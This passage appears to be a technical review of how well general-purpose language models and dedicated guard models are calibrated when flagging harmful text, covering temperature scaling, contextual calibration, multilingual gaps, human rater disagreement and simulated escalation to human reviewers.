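Hu's Safety-Flag, from July 2026, tests general-purpose language models and dedicated guard models on the same texts. It takes about 200 texts from each of seven benchmarks, and roughly half of the texts are harmful. The texts include jailbreak prompts, harmless prompts that sound dangerous, everyday moral judgements and statements about minorities. Each model must decide whether to flag each text. The balance matters because a model that flagged everything would score perfectly on an all-harmful dataset.

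The six general-purpose models averaged 94% confidence and 74% accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B mostly raised false alarms, while OLMo-2-7B mostly missed harm. OLMo's ECE was 0.127 across all the texts but ranged from 0.039 to 0.446 on individual benchmarks. It did worst on BeaverTails, where it missed 94% of the harmful texts.

When Hu set aside for review the half of the texts that the models were least confident about, the six models' average error rate on the rest was 15%, compared with 26% on all the texts. The half set aside therefore contained about 71% of the errors. This share was 84% for Qwen2.5-32B and 62% for OLMo. Reviewing half of all traffic would be expensive on a large platform, and a 15% error rate on the rest would still be high.

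Hu compared these models with four dedicated guards on six of the benchmarks, leaving out the moral judgements because the guards' policies don't cover them:

| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models (average) | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 |
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 |

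The guards appear better calibrated than the general-purpose models, but two factors exaggerate the difference. First, Aegis and WildGuard were trained on data that overlaps with the benchmarks of the same names. Without the overlapping cases, the guards' average ECE was 0.13. Second, Llama-3.1-8B raises the general-purpose models' average ECE. Qwen2.5-32B averaged about 0.14 on the same six benchmarks, lower than Llama Guard 3 or ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma's miss rate is high partly because its policy covers only four kinds of harm.

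### Why temperature scaling gave such different results

In Liu and colleagues' tests, temperature scaling lowered a guard's average ECE by at most 0.033. In Hu's tests, it reduced the ECE of the six general-purpose models by factors of 2.8 to 6.0. Mistral-7B's ECE, for example, fell from 0.198 to 0.035.

The two studies differ mainly in the data used for fitting. Hu fitted each temperature on a random half of the texts and tested it on the other half, so both halves had the same mix of texts. Liu and colleagues fitted each temperature on the 450 prompts in XSTest and applied it to all the other datasets. WildGuard was already well calibrated on XSTest, with an ECE of 0.050, so fitting there could reveal little about its miscalibration on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where its ECE was 0.338.

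Liu and colleagues checked this by fitting temperatures on 100 examples from the training data of WildGuardMix, one of the benchmarks. On that benchmark's test prompts, the original Llama Guard's ECE fell from 0.286 to 0.199 with the new temperature, compared with 0.260 with the temperature fitted on XSTest. Fitting on matching data clearly helped, but a large error remained.

Part of that error comes from a bias towards labelling prompts "safe", which temperature scaling can't correct. Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the harmful prompts in this test and flagged 2.4% of the safe ones. Given these rates and the size of each class, about 93% of its "unsafe" labels and about 67% of its "safe" labels were correct.

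Two differences in method may also have widened the gap between the results. Liu and colleagues allowed temperatures only up to 5, while five of Hu's six models needed higher ones. Hu computed the corrected ECE on all seven benchmarks together, so opposite errors on different benchmarks could cancel. Liu and colleagues prevented this by computing ECE separately for each dataset and then averaging.

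### Where contextual calibration helped and where it did harm

Contextual calibration adjusts a guard's scores according to the score it gives a blank message. Liu and colleagues found that it was the best correction for prompts, since it lowered average ECE for five of the six guards. However, most guards give a blank message a low harm score, so the correction raises their other scores. On an all-harmful dataset, higher scores almost always look like better calibration. The picture changes when the averages cover only the five datasets with both safe and harmful prompts:

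| Guard | All seven datasets: before | After | Five mixed datasets: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.285 | 0.258 | 0.197 | 0.178 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.229 | 0.200 | 0.207 | 0.220 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.192 | 0.199 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 0.227 | 0.217 | 0.197 | 0.152 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 0.220 | 0.218 | 0.155 | 0.157 |
| WildGuard | 0.144 | 0.241 | 0.181 | 0.337 |

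On the mixed datasets, the correction helped only the original Llama Guard and Aegis-Guard-Defensive. It multiplied the odds of harm by about 3 for Llama Guard and divided them by about 2.4 for Aegis-Guard-Defensive, which gave a blank message a harm score of 0.706. For WildGuard, it multiplied the odds by about 200, which worsened calibration most on datasets with many safe prompts. On ToxicChat, for example, where 13% of messages are toxic, WildGuard's ECE rose from 0.198 to 0.390.

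Contextual calibration made seven of the nine guards less well calibrated on replies, and MD-Judge's average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.114 to 0.333. Five guards gave "safe" a probability of at least 89% when both the prompt and the reply were blank, and each one's average ECE rose by at least 0.066. A score near 0 or 1 on a blank message therefore suggests that the correction is likely to overshoot.

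### Verbalised confidence against token probabilities

As described earlier, Hu found that stated confidence was better calibrated than uncorrected token probabilities for all six general-purpose models. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports the reverse for African languages. On AfriMMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the ECE was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities. In English, the two were about equal.

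A likely cause is that models state nearly the same confidence for easy and hard inputs. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small instruction-tuned models state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. Confidence that high is well calibrated only if the model is almost always correct when it states it.

Suppose a model reports 90% confidence in every answer. If it is right 74% of the time, its ECE is 0.16, better than the 0.20 from token probabilities averaging 94%. If it is right only 40% of the time, its ECE is 0.50. Token probabilities may be better calibrated in that case because they can fall when questions get harder. This would fit both results, since Hu's models were right about three-quarters of the time, whereas an ECE of 0.561 from overconfidence requires at least 56% of answers to be wrong.

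Hu's result also depends on leaving the token probabilities uncorrected. For Mistral-7B, the ECE was 0.166 for stated confidence and 0.197 for token probabilities, but temperature scaling reduced the token-probability ECE to 0.035. After this correction, token probabilities were better calibrated than stated confidence for five of the six models, all except OLMo. Stated confidence might also improve with a correction.

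Results also depend on how researchers measure confidence. "Token confidence" can mean the probability of one answer word or of a whole sequence, and asking a model to state its confidence as a number can change its answer. In the African-language test, the two prompts produced the same answer on 73% of questions. The gap remained on those questions alone, so different answers don't explain it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the choice of measurement can change which signal looks better, even when the answers are identical. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) therefore asks researchers to state which signal they are testing.

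### Guards from 2026 on familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Some newer guards are well calibrated on inputs similar to their training data. Na reports an ECE of 0.043 for a guard that outputs only a label, and temperature scaling reduced it to 0.015. Na also tested a reasoning guard, and 99.8% of its scores were almost exactly 0 or 1. When Na limited false alarms to 1%, this guard kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content.

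*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a classifier can be well calibrated on standard tests but poorly calibrated on other kinds of input. The smallest Qwen3Guard model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had an ECE between 0.02 and 0.09 on eight standard tests of prompts and replies. Its ECE was 0.49 on logs of AI agents using tools, and 0.41 and 0.40 on two benchmarks where each case comes with its own written policy. The model's F1 score on the agent logs was only 9.8%, so most of the error there probably comes from unsafe logs that it confidently labelled safe.

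Specialised guards were also poorly calibrated outside their speciality. PolicyGuard-4B, which checks whether an agent follows a given policy, had ECEs of 0.15 and 0.08 on the policy benchmarks but 0.45 on the agent logs. Every existing guard whose calibration Pham and colleagues could measure had an ECE above 0.30 on at least one of the three benchmarks.

Their own guard, UniGuard, learns from 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten in several forms, such as a prompt, a conversation and an agent log. Training compares the guard's confidence c on one form with r, the average probability that it gives the correct label on other forms of the same case. The penalty is:

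0.2 × max(0, c − r − 0.05)² + 0.1 × max(0, r − c − 0.05)²

If c is 0.95 and r is 0.60, the penalty is 0.2 × 0.30² = 0.018. Swapping the two values halves the penalty, because Pham and colleagues consider overconfidence more dangerous than underconfidence. UniGuard's ECE on the three unfamiliar benchmarks was between 0.06 and 0.10. Without the penalty, its ECE averaged 0.30, and using temperature scaling instead, fitted on the same synthetic cases, reduced the average only to 0.18.

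The penalty also made a confidence threshold transfer better to unfamiliar benchmarks. Pham and colleagues chose a threshold that would automate at least 80% of decisions on their development data. On the unfamiliar benchmarks, UniGuard automated 73% to 78% of decisions at its threshold, compared with 34% to 42% for the version without the penalty. That version was more accurate on the smaller share of decisions it automated, so an operator with plenty of reviewers might still prefer it.

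Results from different papers are hard to compare even when the guard model is the same. On ToxicChat, the smallest Qwen3Guard has an F1 score of 64% in Lek and colleagues' tests and 75% in Pham and colleagues'. One possible reason is that Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which testers must count as either safe or unsafe. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) found that counting it as unsafe raised the share of harmful texts caught from 47% to 84% but lowered the share of flags that were correct from 89% to 69%. This choice would also change calibration results.

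### Calibration in other languages

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 decision models in 14 languages. A decision model is a language model trained to return a probability for each possible answer to a question, such as which tool to use or whether a text is harmful. On matched items, accuracy was 3.5 percentage points lower on average in the other languages than in English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower, so the models were more overconfident in those languages.

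The mismatch between accuracy and confidence was larger on content-safety tasks, where accuracy fell by 4.3 points and confidence by 1.3. Swahili had the worst result, with overconfidence on safety tasks 11.6 points higher than in English. On one human-translated set of toxicity items, accuracy fell by 37 points in Swahili and 20 in Thai.

The effect was smaller in Tamil, where accuracy on safety tasks fell by 5 points, compared with 15 in Swahili. But a language model had translated the Tamil toxicity items, which may have made them easier. When Du and colleagues gave the models human and machine translations of the same items from two other benchmarks, accuracy was higher on the machine translations in all 23 comparisons. A developer who machine-translates an English safety benchmark could therefore miss much of the problem.

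Thresholds set in English also failed to maintain accuracy in other languages. Across all tasks, Du and colleagues chose thresholds at which 95% of accepted English answers were correct. At those thresholds, only 90% of accepted Tamil answers were correct, which doubled the error rate. New thresholds set with 200 labelled items per language raised accuracy on accepted answers to 94.7% on average, but the models abstained more often. Reaching 95% in Tamil meant accepting only 60% of answers, compared with 80% at the English threshold. Fitting a separate temperature for each language on 500 items reduced ECE from 0.041 to 0.029, while using the English temperature left the models underconfident.

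The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the underlying language model. In Tamil, models built on Qwen3.8 lost 15.4 points, compared with 4.0 for those built on Gemma 4.

### What balanced benchmarks leave out

The base-rate correction works only if benchmark texts resemble live texts of the same class, and Hu's estimates of expected loss show how much that matters. If 1% of texts are harmful and both kinds of error count equally, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest expected loss of the six general-purpose models, at 0.99 × 0.098 + 0.01 × 0.541, or about 0.10 per text. But a site that flagged nothing would have an expected loss of only 0.01. Even if a miss counted ten times as much as a false alarm, flagging nothing would have a lower expected loss than using the model, at 0.10 compared with 0.15.

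These models may still be useful on live traffic. Some of the benign texts are deliberately difficult, so live false-alarm rates may be much lower, but the benchmark can't measure how much lower. Safety-Flag contains only English texts and single-turn tasks, so it doesn't test other languages or how scores change over a long conversation.

Benchmark labels can depend heavily on where a score is cut off. Harsh and colleagues assembled 79,331 texts to compare 14 guard models, and all the safe texts come from one dataset, RealToxicityPrompts, whose labels are Perspective scores cut off at 0.5. Raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers the share of texts labelled harmful in the whole benchmark from 90.6% to 24.5%. It also lowers the share of Qwen3Guard's flags that count as correct from 96.5% to 33.8%, although the model's answers stay the same. Testing calibration on these labels would largely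 measure agreement with Perspective at an arbitrary cut-off.

Hu kept the original labels of the seven benchmarks and had two language models relabel 150 of the texts as a check. Agreement was high overall, at 0.89 and 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, but only 0.68 and 0.61 on the 25 texts from Aegis. Some disagreement is unavoidable when a benchmark gives a single label to a text that readers would label differently, which is why Yadav's audit of Civil Comments instead used the share of raters who chose a label.

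Public benchmarks are also too small to test the very high scores at which texts are removed when harm is rare. Safety-Flag has about 700 benign texts, so a filter with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would flag fewer than one of them on average.

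## Measuring confidence when human raters disagree

Every calibration test needs correct answers, and most benchmarks provide them by giving each text a single label. But raters often disagree about satire, coded language that sounds harmless to outsiders, and reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves. If half the raters call a comment toxic and half do not, it is unclear what score would be correct.

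### How ratings vary with the rater

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports a survey in which 17,280 people in the United States each rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people rated each comment, and most comments drew some disagreement. The researchers estimated how each trait changed the odds that a person would call a comment at least moderately toxic, holding the other traits constant. The odds were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ people, 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content, and 0.78 times as high for people who had witnessed such content. Gender made no significant difference.

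Odds ratios can make these gaps look larger than they are. If someone outside the LGBTQ+ group has a 30% chance of calling a comment toxic, an odds ratio of 1.64 means that someone in the group has a 41% chance. Much of the disagreement must therefore be between members of the same group. The survey's test of Perspective is consistent with this. Setting a separate threshold for each demographic group raised accuracy at predicting which comments people wanted to avoid by at most 21%, while setting one for each person raised it from 37% to 68%. The gain from personal thresholds is probably inflated, because the researchers seem to have chosen and scored each one on the same 20 comments.

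Raters' beliefs may matter more than their demographics in how they rate posts. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 people to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their attitudes. The more strongly people endorsed racist beliefs, the less offensive they found anti-Black posts, with a correlation of −0.51. Black and white raters differed much less, with average ratings of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5. For posts in African American English, racist beliefs correlated only weakly with rating the posts as racist (0.09) and not significantly with rating them as offensive. In a second study with 571 posts, more conservative raters gave higher racism ratings to African American English posts containing a reclaimed slur.

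Sap and colleagues also found that, on anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and 0.17 with those of everyone else. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. Both correlations are low, so the scores didn't closely match either group's ratings.

### Three targets for one score

Suppose ten people rate a comment, five call it toxic, and a classifier gives it a harm score of 0.97. Four of the ten belong to the community that the comment mentions. Whether 0.97 is a good score depends on the target:

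| Target | Correct value | Error of a 0.97 score |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label, if a tie counts as toxic | 1 | 0.03 |
| Majority label, if a tie counts as safe | 0 | 0.97 |
| Share of raters who object | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Judgment of the community, if all four object | 1 | 0.03 |
| Judgment of the community, if none of the four objects | 0 | 0.97 |

If the target is the majority label, the score is either almost perfect or almost as wrong as possible, depending on how ties are broken. (Yadav counts a tie as toxic.) The share of raters who called the text toxic doesn't depend on a tie-breaking rule. Ten raters are too few to estimate the share among all readers precisely. It could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8, but the score of 0.97 is well outside that range.

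The community's judgment could agree with the score or contradict it. All four members may recognise a coded insult that most of the other raters miss, or see that a reclaimed slur is friendly. Four people are weak evidence for either conclusion, because even if only 70% of the community would object to a comment, all four members of a random sample would object 24% of the time.

The majority label depends on how many people vote. If 70% of all readers would object to a comment, a single random reader will object with probability 0.70, most of a random group of five will object with probability 0.84, and most of a random group of 101 will almost certainly object. A score of 0.70, 0.84 or nearly 1 could therefore be correct for the same comment, depending on how many raters' votes determine the label.

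### What goes wrong with majority labels

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows that expected calibration error (ECE) can penalize a model that reflects human disagreement perfectly. It uses a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, and imagines a model that gives each label a probability equal to the share of raters who chose it. This model's top label always matched the majority, so its accuracy was 100%, but its average confidence was only about 75%. Its ECE was therefore 0.25. An ordinary trained model, whose predictions matched the raters' judgments much less closely, had a lower ECE of 0.14.

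Baan and colleagues conclude that ECE does not apply where people disagree. A narrower conclusion is also possible, that ECE tested the perfect model against the majority's choice, while the model predicts what a random rater would choose. For an operator who cares only about the majority's verdict, 75% confidence is too low for a label that always matches that verdict.

To compare a model with the whole split, Baan and colleagues propose this distance for each text:

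distance = ½ × sum over labels of |model's probability − share of raters|

With two labels, this measure is the gap between the harm score and the share of raters who object, which is 0.47 in the example above. Temperature scaling cut the ordinary model's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but it cut the average gap only from 0.26 to 0.22. The measure needs many raters per text. With ten raters and a true share of 0.5, the observed share is off by 0.12 on average, so even a perfect model would appear to make errors.

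Majority labels also affect corrections. If 70% of raters call a comment toxic, its majority label is "toxic", and fitting a correction to that label favours scores closer to 1. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a small artificial dataset that included one group of items with labels split 70 to 30. Temperature scaling reduced expected calibration error (ECE) against the majority labels from 3.3% to 1.1%, but raised it against randomly drawn raters' labels from 6.3% to 9.6%. Conformal prediction has a similar weakness. Tao and colleagues cite earlier work on skin images in which label sets calibrated on majority labels fell short of their target coverage of experts' judgments by up to 10%.

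The remedy is to fit the correction to individual ratings. One randomly chosen rating per item is enough, because the correction is fitted across many items. If half of the individual ratings for comments scored 0.97 are "toxic", the correction lowers 0.97 to 0.5. In tests on images and sentence pairs, Tao and colleagues found that temperature scaling worked as well with one rating per item as with the full split of ratings.

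Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, found much the same for online abuse. Their models graded 9,553 Instagram comments as mild, moderate or severe cyberbullying. One model's Brier score, measured against the split among five raters, was 0.294 before correction. Temperature scaling fitted to majority labels lowered it to 0.182, because the model had been very overconfident. A correction with 12 fitted numbers, based on the raters' splits, lowered it to 0.144, and also retraining the model on the splits lowered it only slightly further, to 0.137. Even a perfect model would score about 0.069, because five raters are a small sample. Fitting the correction to one rater's label per comment worked almost as well as using all five. On two other datasets, the 12-number correction was no better than temperature scaling. A platform can therefore get most of the benefit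 without retraining its model, but it should keep individual ratings instead of storing only the majority label.

### Yadav's audit of 142,658 comments

A score can match the raters' split on average without showing which comments they disagree on. Yadav tested this on a commercial model, identified only as "System One", that returns probabilities instead of text. Yadav sampled texts from Civil Comments and deliberately included many on which raters had split.

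On average, 49% of raters called a comment toxic when the model scored it at 0.97. On a random sample of ordinary comments, the model's expected calibration error (ECE), measured against the share of raters who called each comment toxic, was 0.33. Isotonic regression reduced it to 0.13, which is still a large error.

Yadav then used AUROC to measure how well the model's confidence identified contested comments, the quarter on which raters disagreed most. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen contested comment ranks above a randomly chosen uncontested one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Ranking comments by how close their scores were to 0.5 gave an AUROC of 0.46. For example, the model gave a score of 0.96 to "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain", which 59% of raters called toxic. Bisharat and colleagues got a similar AUROC, 0.54, for cyberbullying,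 and calibration did not improve it.

A different signal worked better. Along with the main question, Yadav asked the model whether each comment was severely toxic, obscene, threatening, insulting, an identity attack or sexually explicit. For each answer with probability q, the uncertainty is:

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

The binary entropy of an answer with probability q is 1 bit when q is 0.5 and 0 when q is 0 or 1. Yadav averages it over the six sub-questions and calls the result "decomposition-spread", although it measures how close the answers are to 0.5, not how far apart they are. Suppose a comment scores 0.96 for toxicity, and the model gives 0.6 for insult, 0.5 for identity attack, 0.3 for obscenity and 0.05 for the other three. The average entropy is 0.62. If all six answers were 0.01 or 0.99, it would be 0.08. Ranking comments by this average gave an AUROC of 0.75.

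The choice of sub-questions matters. Three questions about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targets a person gave an AUROC of only 0.52, while every set of three from the original six did better, averaging 0.72. The low score is surprising because sarcasm and coded language typically cause disagreement. However, the original six questions match categories that Civil Comments records, which may give them an advantage on that dataset.

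Other results also suggest that the method has limited reach. On 435 comments that Yadav used to compare several systems, its AUROC was 0.61, against 0.56 for the model's ordinary confidence. Perspective's ordinary confidence reached 0.75 on the same comments and did better than its own sub-questions, though Perspective had been trained on Civil Comments. The method failed on a second dataset of 7,599 comments labelled for hate speech, with an AUROC of 0.52. Yadav thinks this is because sub-questions about toxicity do not match the reasons people disagree about hate speech. That is plausible, but Yadav has not yet tested questions written for hate speech.

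### When the aim is lower cost

The ranking of the two signals reverses if the purpose of review is to avoid serious errors. Yadav used the losses from the three-action policy and averaged them over review queues of different sizes. Choosing comments by the model's ordinary confidence gave an average loss of 0.504. Choosing them by the sub-questions gave 0.542, hardly better than the 0.546 from choosing at random. Choosing with perfect knowledge of the losses would have given 0.417.

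Under these losses, reviewing an evenly split comment doesn't reduce the loss, and ordinary confidence did well only because its scores happened to be miscalibrated. Ranking recalibrated scores by their distance from the loss-based threshold gave the same 0.504 without relying on that miscalibration. Yadav also tried 15 combinations of losses. Ordinary confidence did best in all 12 where a miss carried at least three times the loss of a false alarm, and the sub-questions did best in the three where it carried twice the loss.

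Yadav therefore gives good evidence that finding disagreement and finding serious mistakes are separate tasks, but weaker evidence on how to find disagreement, and weaker still on how System One, the cheap model, compares with larger ones. Yadav gave 56 comments to 14 large models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude, Gemini 3 and Grok. At separating toxic comments from safe ones, System One had an AUROC of 0.83, and the large models ranged from 0.84 to 0.905. Only the best, GPT-5.6-sol, was significantly better than System One, but a test on 56 comments would detect only large differences. System One's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.155, compared with 0.050 for GPT-5.6-sol and 0.189 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The large models stated their probabilities in words while System One returned them directly, which may also have affected calibration.

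### Predicting the disagreement itself

Instead of inferring disagreement from confidence, a model can learn to predict it. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* described an early version in 2024. If a is the share of raters who call a comment toxic, the disagreement is:

d = 1 − 2 × |a − 0.5|

The disagreement score, d, is 1 for a five-to-five split, 0.2 for a nine-to-one split, and 0 for full agreement. The researchers trained one network to predict both the toxicity label and d, using comments with at least ten raters. They then used conformal prediction to give each predicted d an interval that should contain the true value 90% of the time. A comment goes to a moderator if its label set contains both "toxic" and "non-toxic", or if the top of the interval exceeds a limit the moderator chooses.

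The intervals were too wide to be very informative. With the simplest method, they spanned about 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. A prediction of 0.5 would have an interval from 0.18 to 0.82, which covers splits among raters from nine-to-one to six-to-four. The narrowest intervals, at 0.52, contained the true value only 79% of the time. With the threshold set to catch 85% of contested comments, the system also flagged about 56% of the others. Learning both tasks together raised the toxicity F1 score only from 71.6% to at most 72.5%.

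Raters may disagree partly because of the text itself. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, found a moderate correlation between predicted and actual disagreement about offensive language. Disagreement was harder to predict for comments on which raters took opposing sides, and models often underestimated how opposed the ratings were. A warning about disagreement would be most useful for these comments.

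*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal methods to compare models with individual raters. It calculates how unusual each person's rating was given a model's probabilities, for four small open models and four moderation datasets. On average, the models were less certain where raters disagreed more. This is consistent with the poor results for finding contested comments, because a trend across groups of comments can be too weak to identify single ones. When a model chose a label that no human rater had chosen, the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones. How often this happens depends partly on the number of raters, because in a large panel almost any label is usually chosen by someone.

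Other models predict what each rater would say. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, trained a classifier with a separate output layer for each of 106 raters, then averaged the layers. Three raters had labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. On posts that split raters between "hate speech" and "offensive", the classifier's average confidence when it was wrong was 0.50, compared with 0.71 for a model trained on majority labels. However, its accuracy on all contested posts was slightly lower, at 54.5% compared with 57.9%. Averaging the layers also discards much of what the model learned about individual raters.

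Jury learning, a method from 2022, avoids this by letting the designer choose whose predicted judgments count. It requires demographic information about raters, which many datasets lack, and enough ratings from each person or group. A model with only one output per text cannot offer that choice. Bisharat and colleagues tested such a model on a dataset about irony, where the majority verdicts of men and women differed on 26% of items. Training on the full distribution of ratings made the model fit both groups better, but it still fit women's ratings worse than men's, by the same margin as before.

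### Noise or information

One view is that disagreement is noise. A platform that removes posts under a written policy needs one answer for each post, and some raters misread the text or the rules. Averaging their ratings works well when their mistakes are independent. If each rater applies the policy correctly 80% of the time, a majority of five is correct 94% of the time. A user who appeals a removal can also reasonably expect the decision to depend on the policy and not on which rater saw the post.

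The opposing view is that many splits reflect real differences in judgment, which more votes cannot remove. Muhumuza and colleagues have some evidence for this from raters who highlighted the words that justified each label. Among pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, 73% highlighted substantially overlapping words, and some highlighted exactly the same ones, which careless reading would not easily explain. Combining votes can even reduce accuracy when most raters lack relevant knowledge. If each rater has a 40% chance of recognising a reclaimed slur as harmless, a majority of five will do so only 32% of the time.

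A written policy reduces this problem only if it settles the disputed point. Bisharat and colleagues' raters had written instructions with an example for each level of severity, yet all five agreed on only 4.1% of the comments. These raters were crowd workers using a fairly fine-grained scale, so trained moderators with a detailed policy might agree much more often. Raters can also agree because they share a mistake. Sap and colleagues note that detailed definitions and raters who are similar to one another may reduce variation, but that some datasets made this way are still biased against African American English.

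For removals and appeals, the best target is the verdict of trained reviewers who apply the policy, with several reviewers for difficult cases. A score calibrated to those verdicts can be used with a threshold that weighs wrongful removals against missed violations. The share of raters who object to a text is useful for research on how people perceive it and for filters that users adjust to their own tolerance. Moderators can also use it to spot divisive cases. It is a poor substitute for the probability of a violation, since a policy may protect speech that most readers dislike.

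Relying on a named community's judgment makes most sense for that community's own forum, or for deciding whether a slur or coded phrase attacks its members. Someone still has to decide who represents the community. Muhumuza and colleagues also warn that rating abuse aimed at their own group can harm raters, and call for fair pay, voluntary participation and mental-health support.

A service can use more than one target. Bisharat and colleagues recommend choosing comments for review by the model's confidence and showing moderators the predicted split among raters, though they have not tested whether this improves decisions. When they chose 30% of comments for review by confidence alone, the model was 77.0% accurate on the rest. Also using the raters' actual disagreement raised this only to 77.2%. But they measured accuracy against the majority label, which cannot show whether reviewers received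 the right comments if the purpose of review is to have people decide questions on which the public is divided.

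## Simulations of sending uncertain items to human reviewers

Sending a text to a reviewer is worthwhile only if the reviewer makes a better decision than the classifier would have. Most studies of escalation use simulated reviewers instead of real ones. Researchers take texts with known labels, let a classifier decide those it scores with high confidence, and pass a limited share to a simulated reviewer, which returns the dataset's label. They then compute one joint score for all the texts. *Efficient, Uncertainty-based Moderation of Neural Networks Text Classifiers* (2022) states the assumption that the human's decision "is deemed correct". Hu found that the least confident half of the texts held most of the errors, but sending that half to reviewers helps only if they correct those errors.

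### Joint accuracy and review efficiency

Kivlichan and colleagues set out this design for toxic comments in 2021. Their joint accuracy is the share of texts that end up with the right label when the reviewer handles a fraction α of them and the classifier handles the rest. They define review efficiency as the share of reviewed texts that the classifier would have got wrong. The two are linked:

joint accuracy = classifier's accuracy + α × review efficiency

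An ordinary BERT classifier classified 92.3% of the Wikipedia comments correctly in the tests. If reviewers checked 5% of the comments, and corrected the 40% of those that the classifier would have got wrong, the joint accuracy of classifier and reviewers would be 0.923 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.943. Efficiency, the share of reviewed comments that the classifier would have got wrong, must eventually fall as reviewers check more comments, because the number of errors is limited. This classifier was wrong on 7.7% of comments, so if reviewers checked 20% of all comments, efficiency could be at most 38.5%.

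Accuracy is a poor measure of a classifier when few comments are harmful. Only about 2.5% of comments in the news dataset were toxic, so labelling every comment safe would be right 97.5% of the time, compared with 96.3% for the BERT classifier. Kivlichan and colleagues therefore prefer a joint AUROC, which measures how well toxic comments are ranked above safe ones after the reviewer has corrected the comments in the queue.

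### The most toxic comments or the most uncertain

Kivlichan and colleagues compared two ways to choose comments for human review, with 0.1% to 20% of comments reviewed. They selected either the comments with the highest harm scores, which is a common practice, or those with scores nearest 0.5, where the model is least certain. Selecting the uncertain comments gave a higher joint AUROC for the model and reviewers across models and percentages reviewed. On Wikipedia comments, switching to this method helped more than any change to the model, including using an ensemble.

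An invented set of 1,000 comments shows why. The scores are calibrated, and the classifier flags everything above 0.5:

| Harm score | Comments | Harmful | Classifier's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 38 | 2 false alarms |
| 0.70 | 60 | 42 | 18 false alarms |
| 0.40 | 50 | 20 | 20 misses |
| 0.02 | 850 | 17 | 17 misses |

With time for 40 reviews, reviewers using the toxicity queue check the comments scored 0.95 and find two errors. Reviewers using the uncertainty queue check 40 comments scored 0.40 and find about 16. With time for 110 reviews, they find about 24 errors using the toxicity queue and 38 using the uncertainty queue. Reviewers using the toxicity queue can't find any toxic comments the classifier missed until they have checked all 100 flagged comments.

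When scores are calibrated, the chance of an error on a comment is the smaller of p and 1 − p, so the uncertainty queue catches at least as many errors on average as any other queue of the same size. In the tests, however, the toxicity queue had better joint accuracy once reviewers handled more than about 10% of Wikipedia comments, or about 5% of news comments for some models. Kivlichan and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers making more false alarms than misses, since a long queue of high-scoring comments includes many false alarms. This suggests that the high scores were too high. The uncertainty queue still had better joint AUROC at those shares, probably because AUROC gives toxic and safe comments equal weight as groups, however rare the toxic ones are. Correcting a miss therefore raises AUROC much more than correcting a false alarm.

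Neither queue suits every site. If only a moderator may remove a comment, comments that score 0.95 also need review, and Kivlichan and colleagues suggest a queue that mixes these with the uncertain ones. Yadav found that if misses are worse than false alarms, the queue should centre on the removal threshold instead of 0.5.

### Predicting which labels are wrong

A review queue based on one score uses only some of the available signals of a language model's uncertainty, so Bachar and colleagues combine several. They prompt a model to classify whether an item belongs to a category such as hate or violence, using one of four codes: 0 for no, 1 for yes, 2 for "inconclusive evidence" and 3 for "inconclusive definition". Code 2 is for items with missing context, such as an unclear video frame, and code 3 is for cases that the policy doesn't settle. Bachar and colleagues propose sending items coded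 2 to senior reviewers and using those coded 3 to improve the policy. The model also outputs a confidence score from 0 to 100 and a confidence band from "very low" to "very high".

They then compute features from the token probabilities, including the probability of the top answer, its lead over the runner-up, and the entropy of the top five. A second model, a simple weighted sum of these features, predicts whether the first model's answer is right. They calibrate its output into a probability and send answers that fall below a tuned cut-off to a reviewer.

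For GPT-4o-mini, the test used about 900 text-category pairs from OpenAI's moderation dataset, including 150 that the model got wrong. The simple rule with the lowest expected cost escalated answers with a small lead over the runner-up. The error predictor cut the expected cost from $132 under that rule to $38, and the number of escalations from 331 to 148. The published F1 scores imply that the predictor caught 105 errors and sent reviewers 43 correct answers, while the simple rule caught 117 errors and sent 214 correct answers. The predictor's review efficiency, the share of escalated answers that were wrong, was 71%, compared with 35% for the simple rule.

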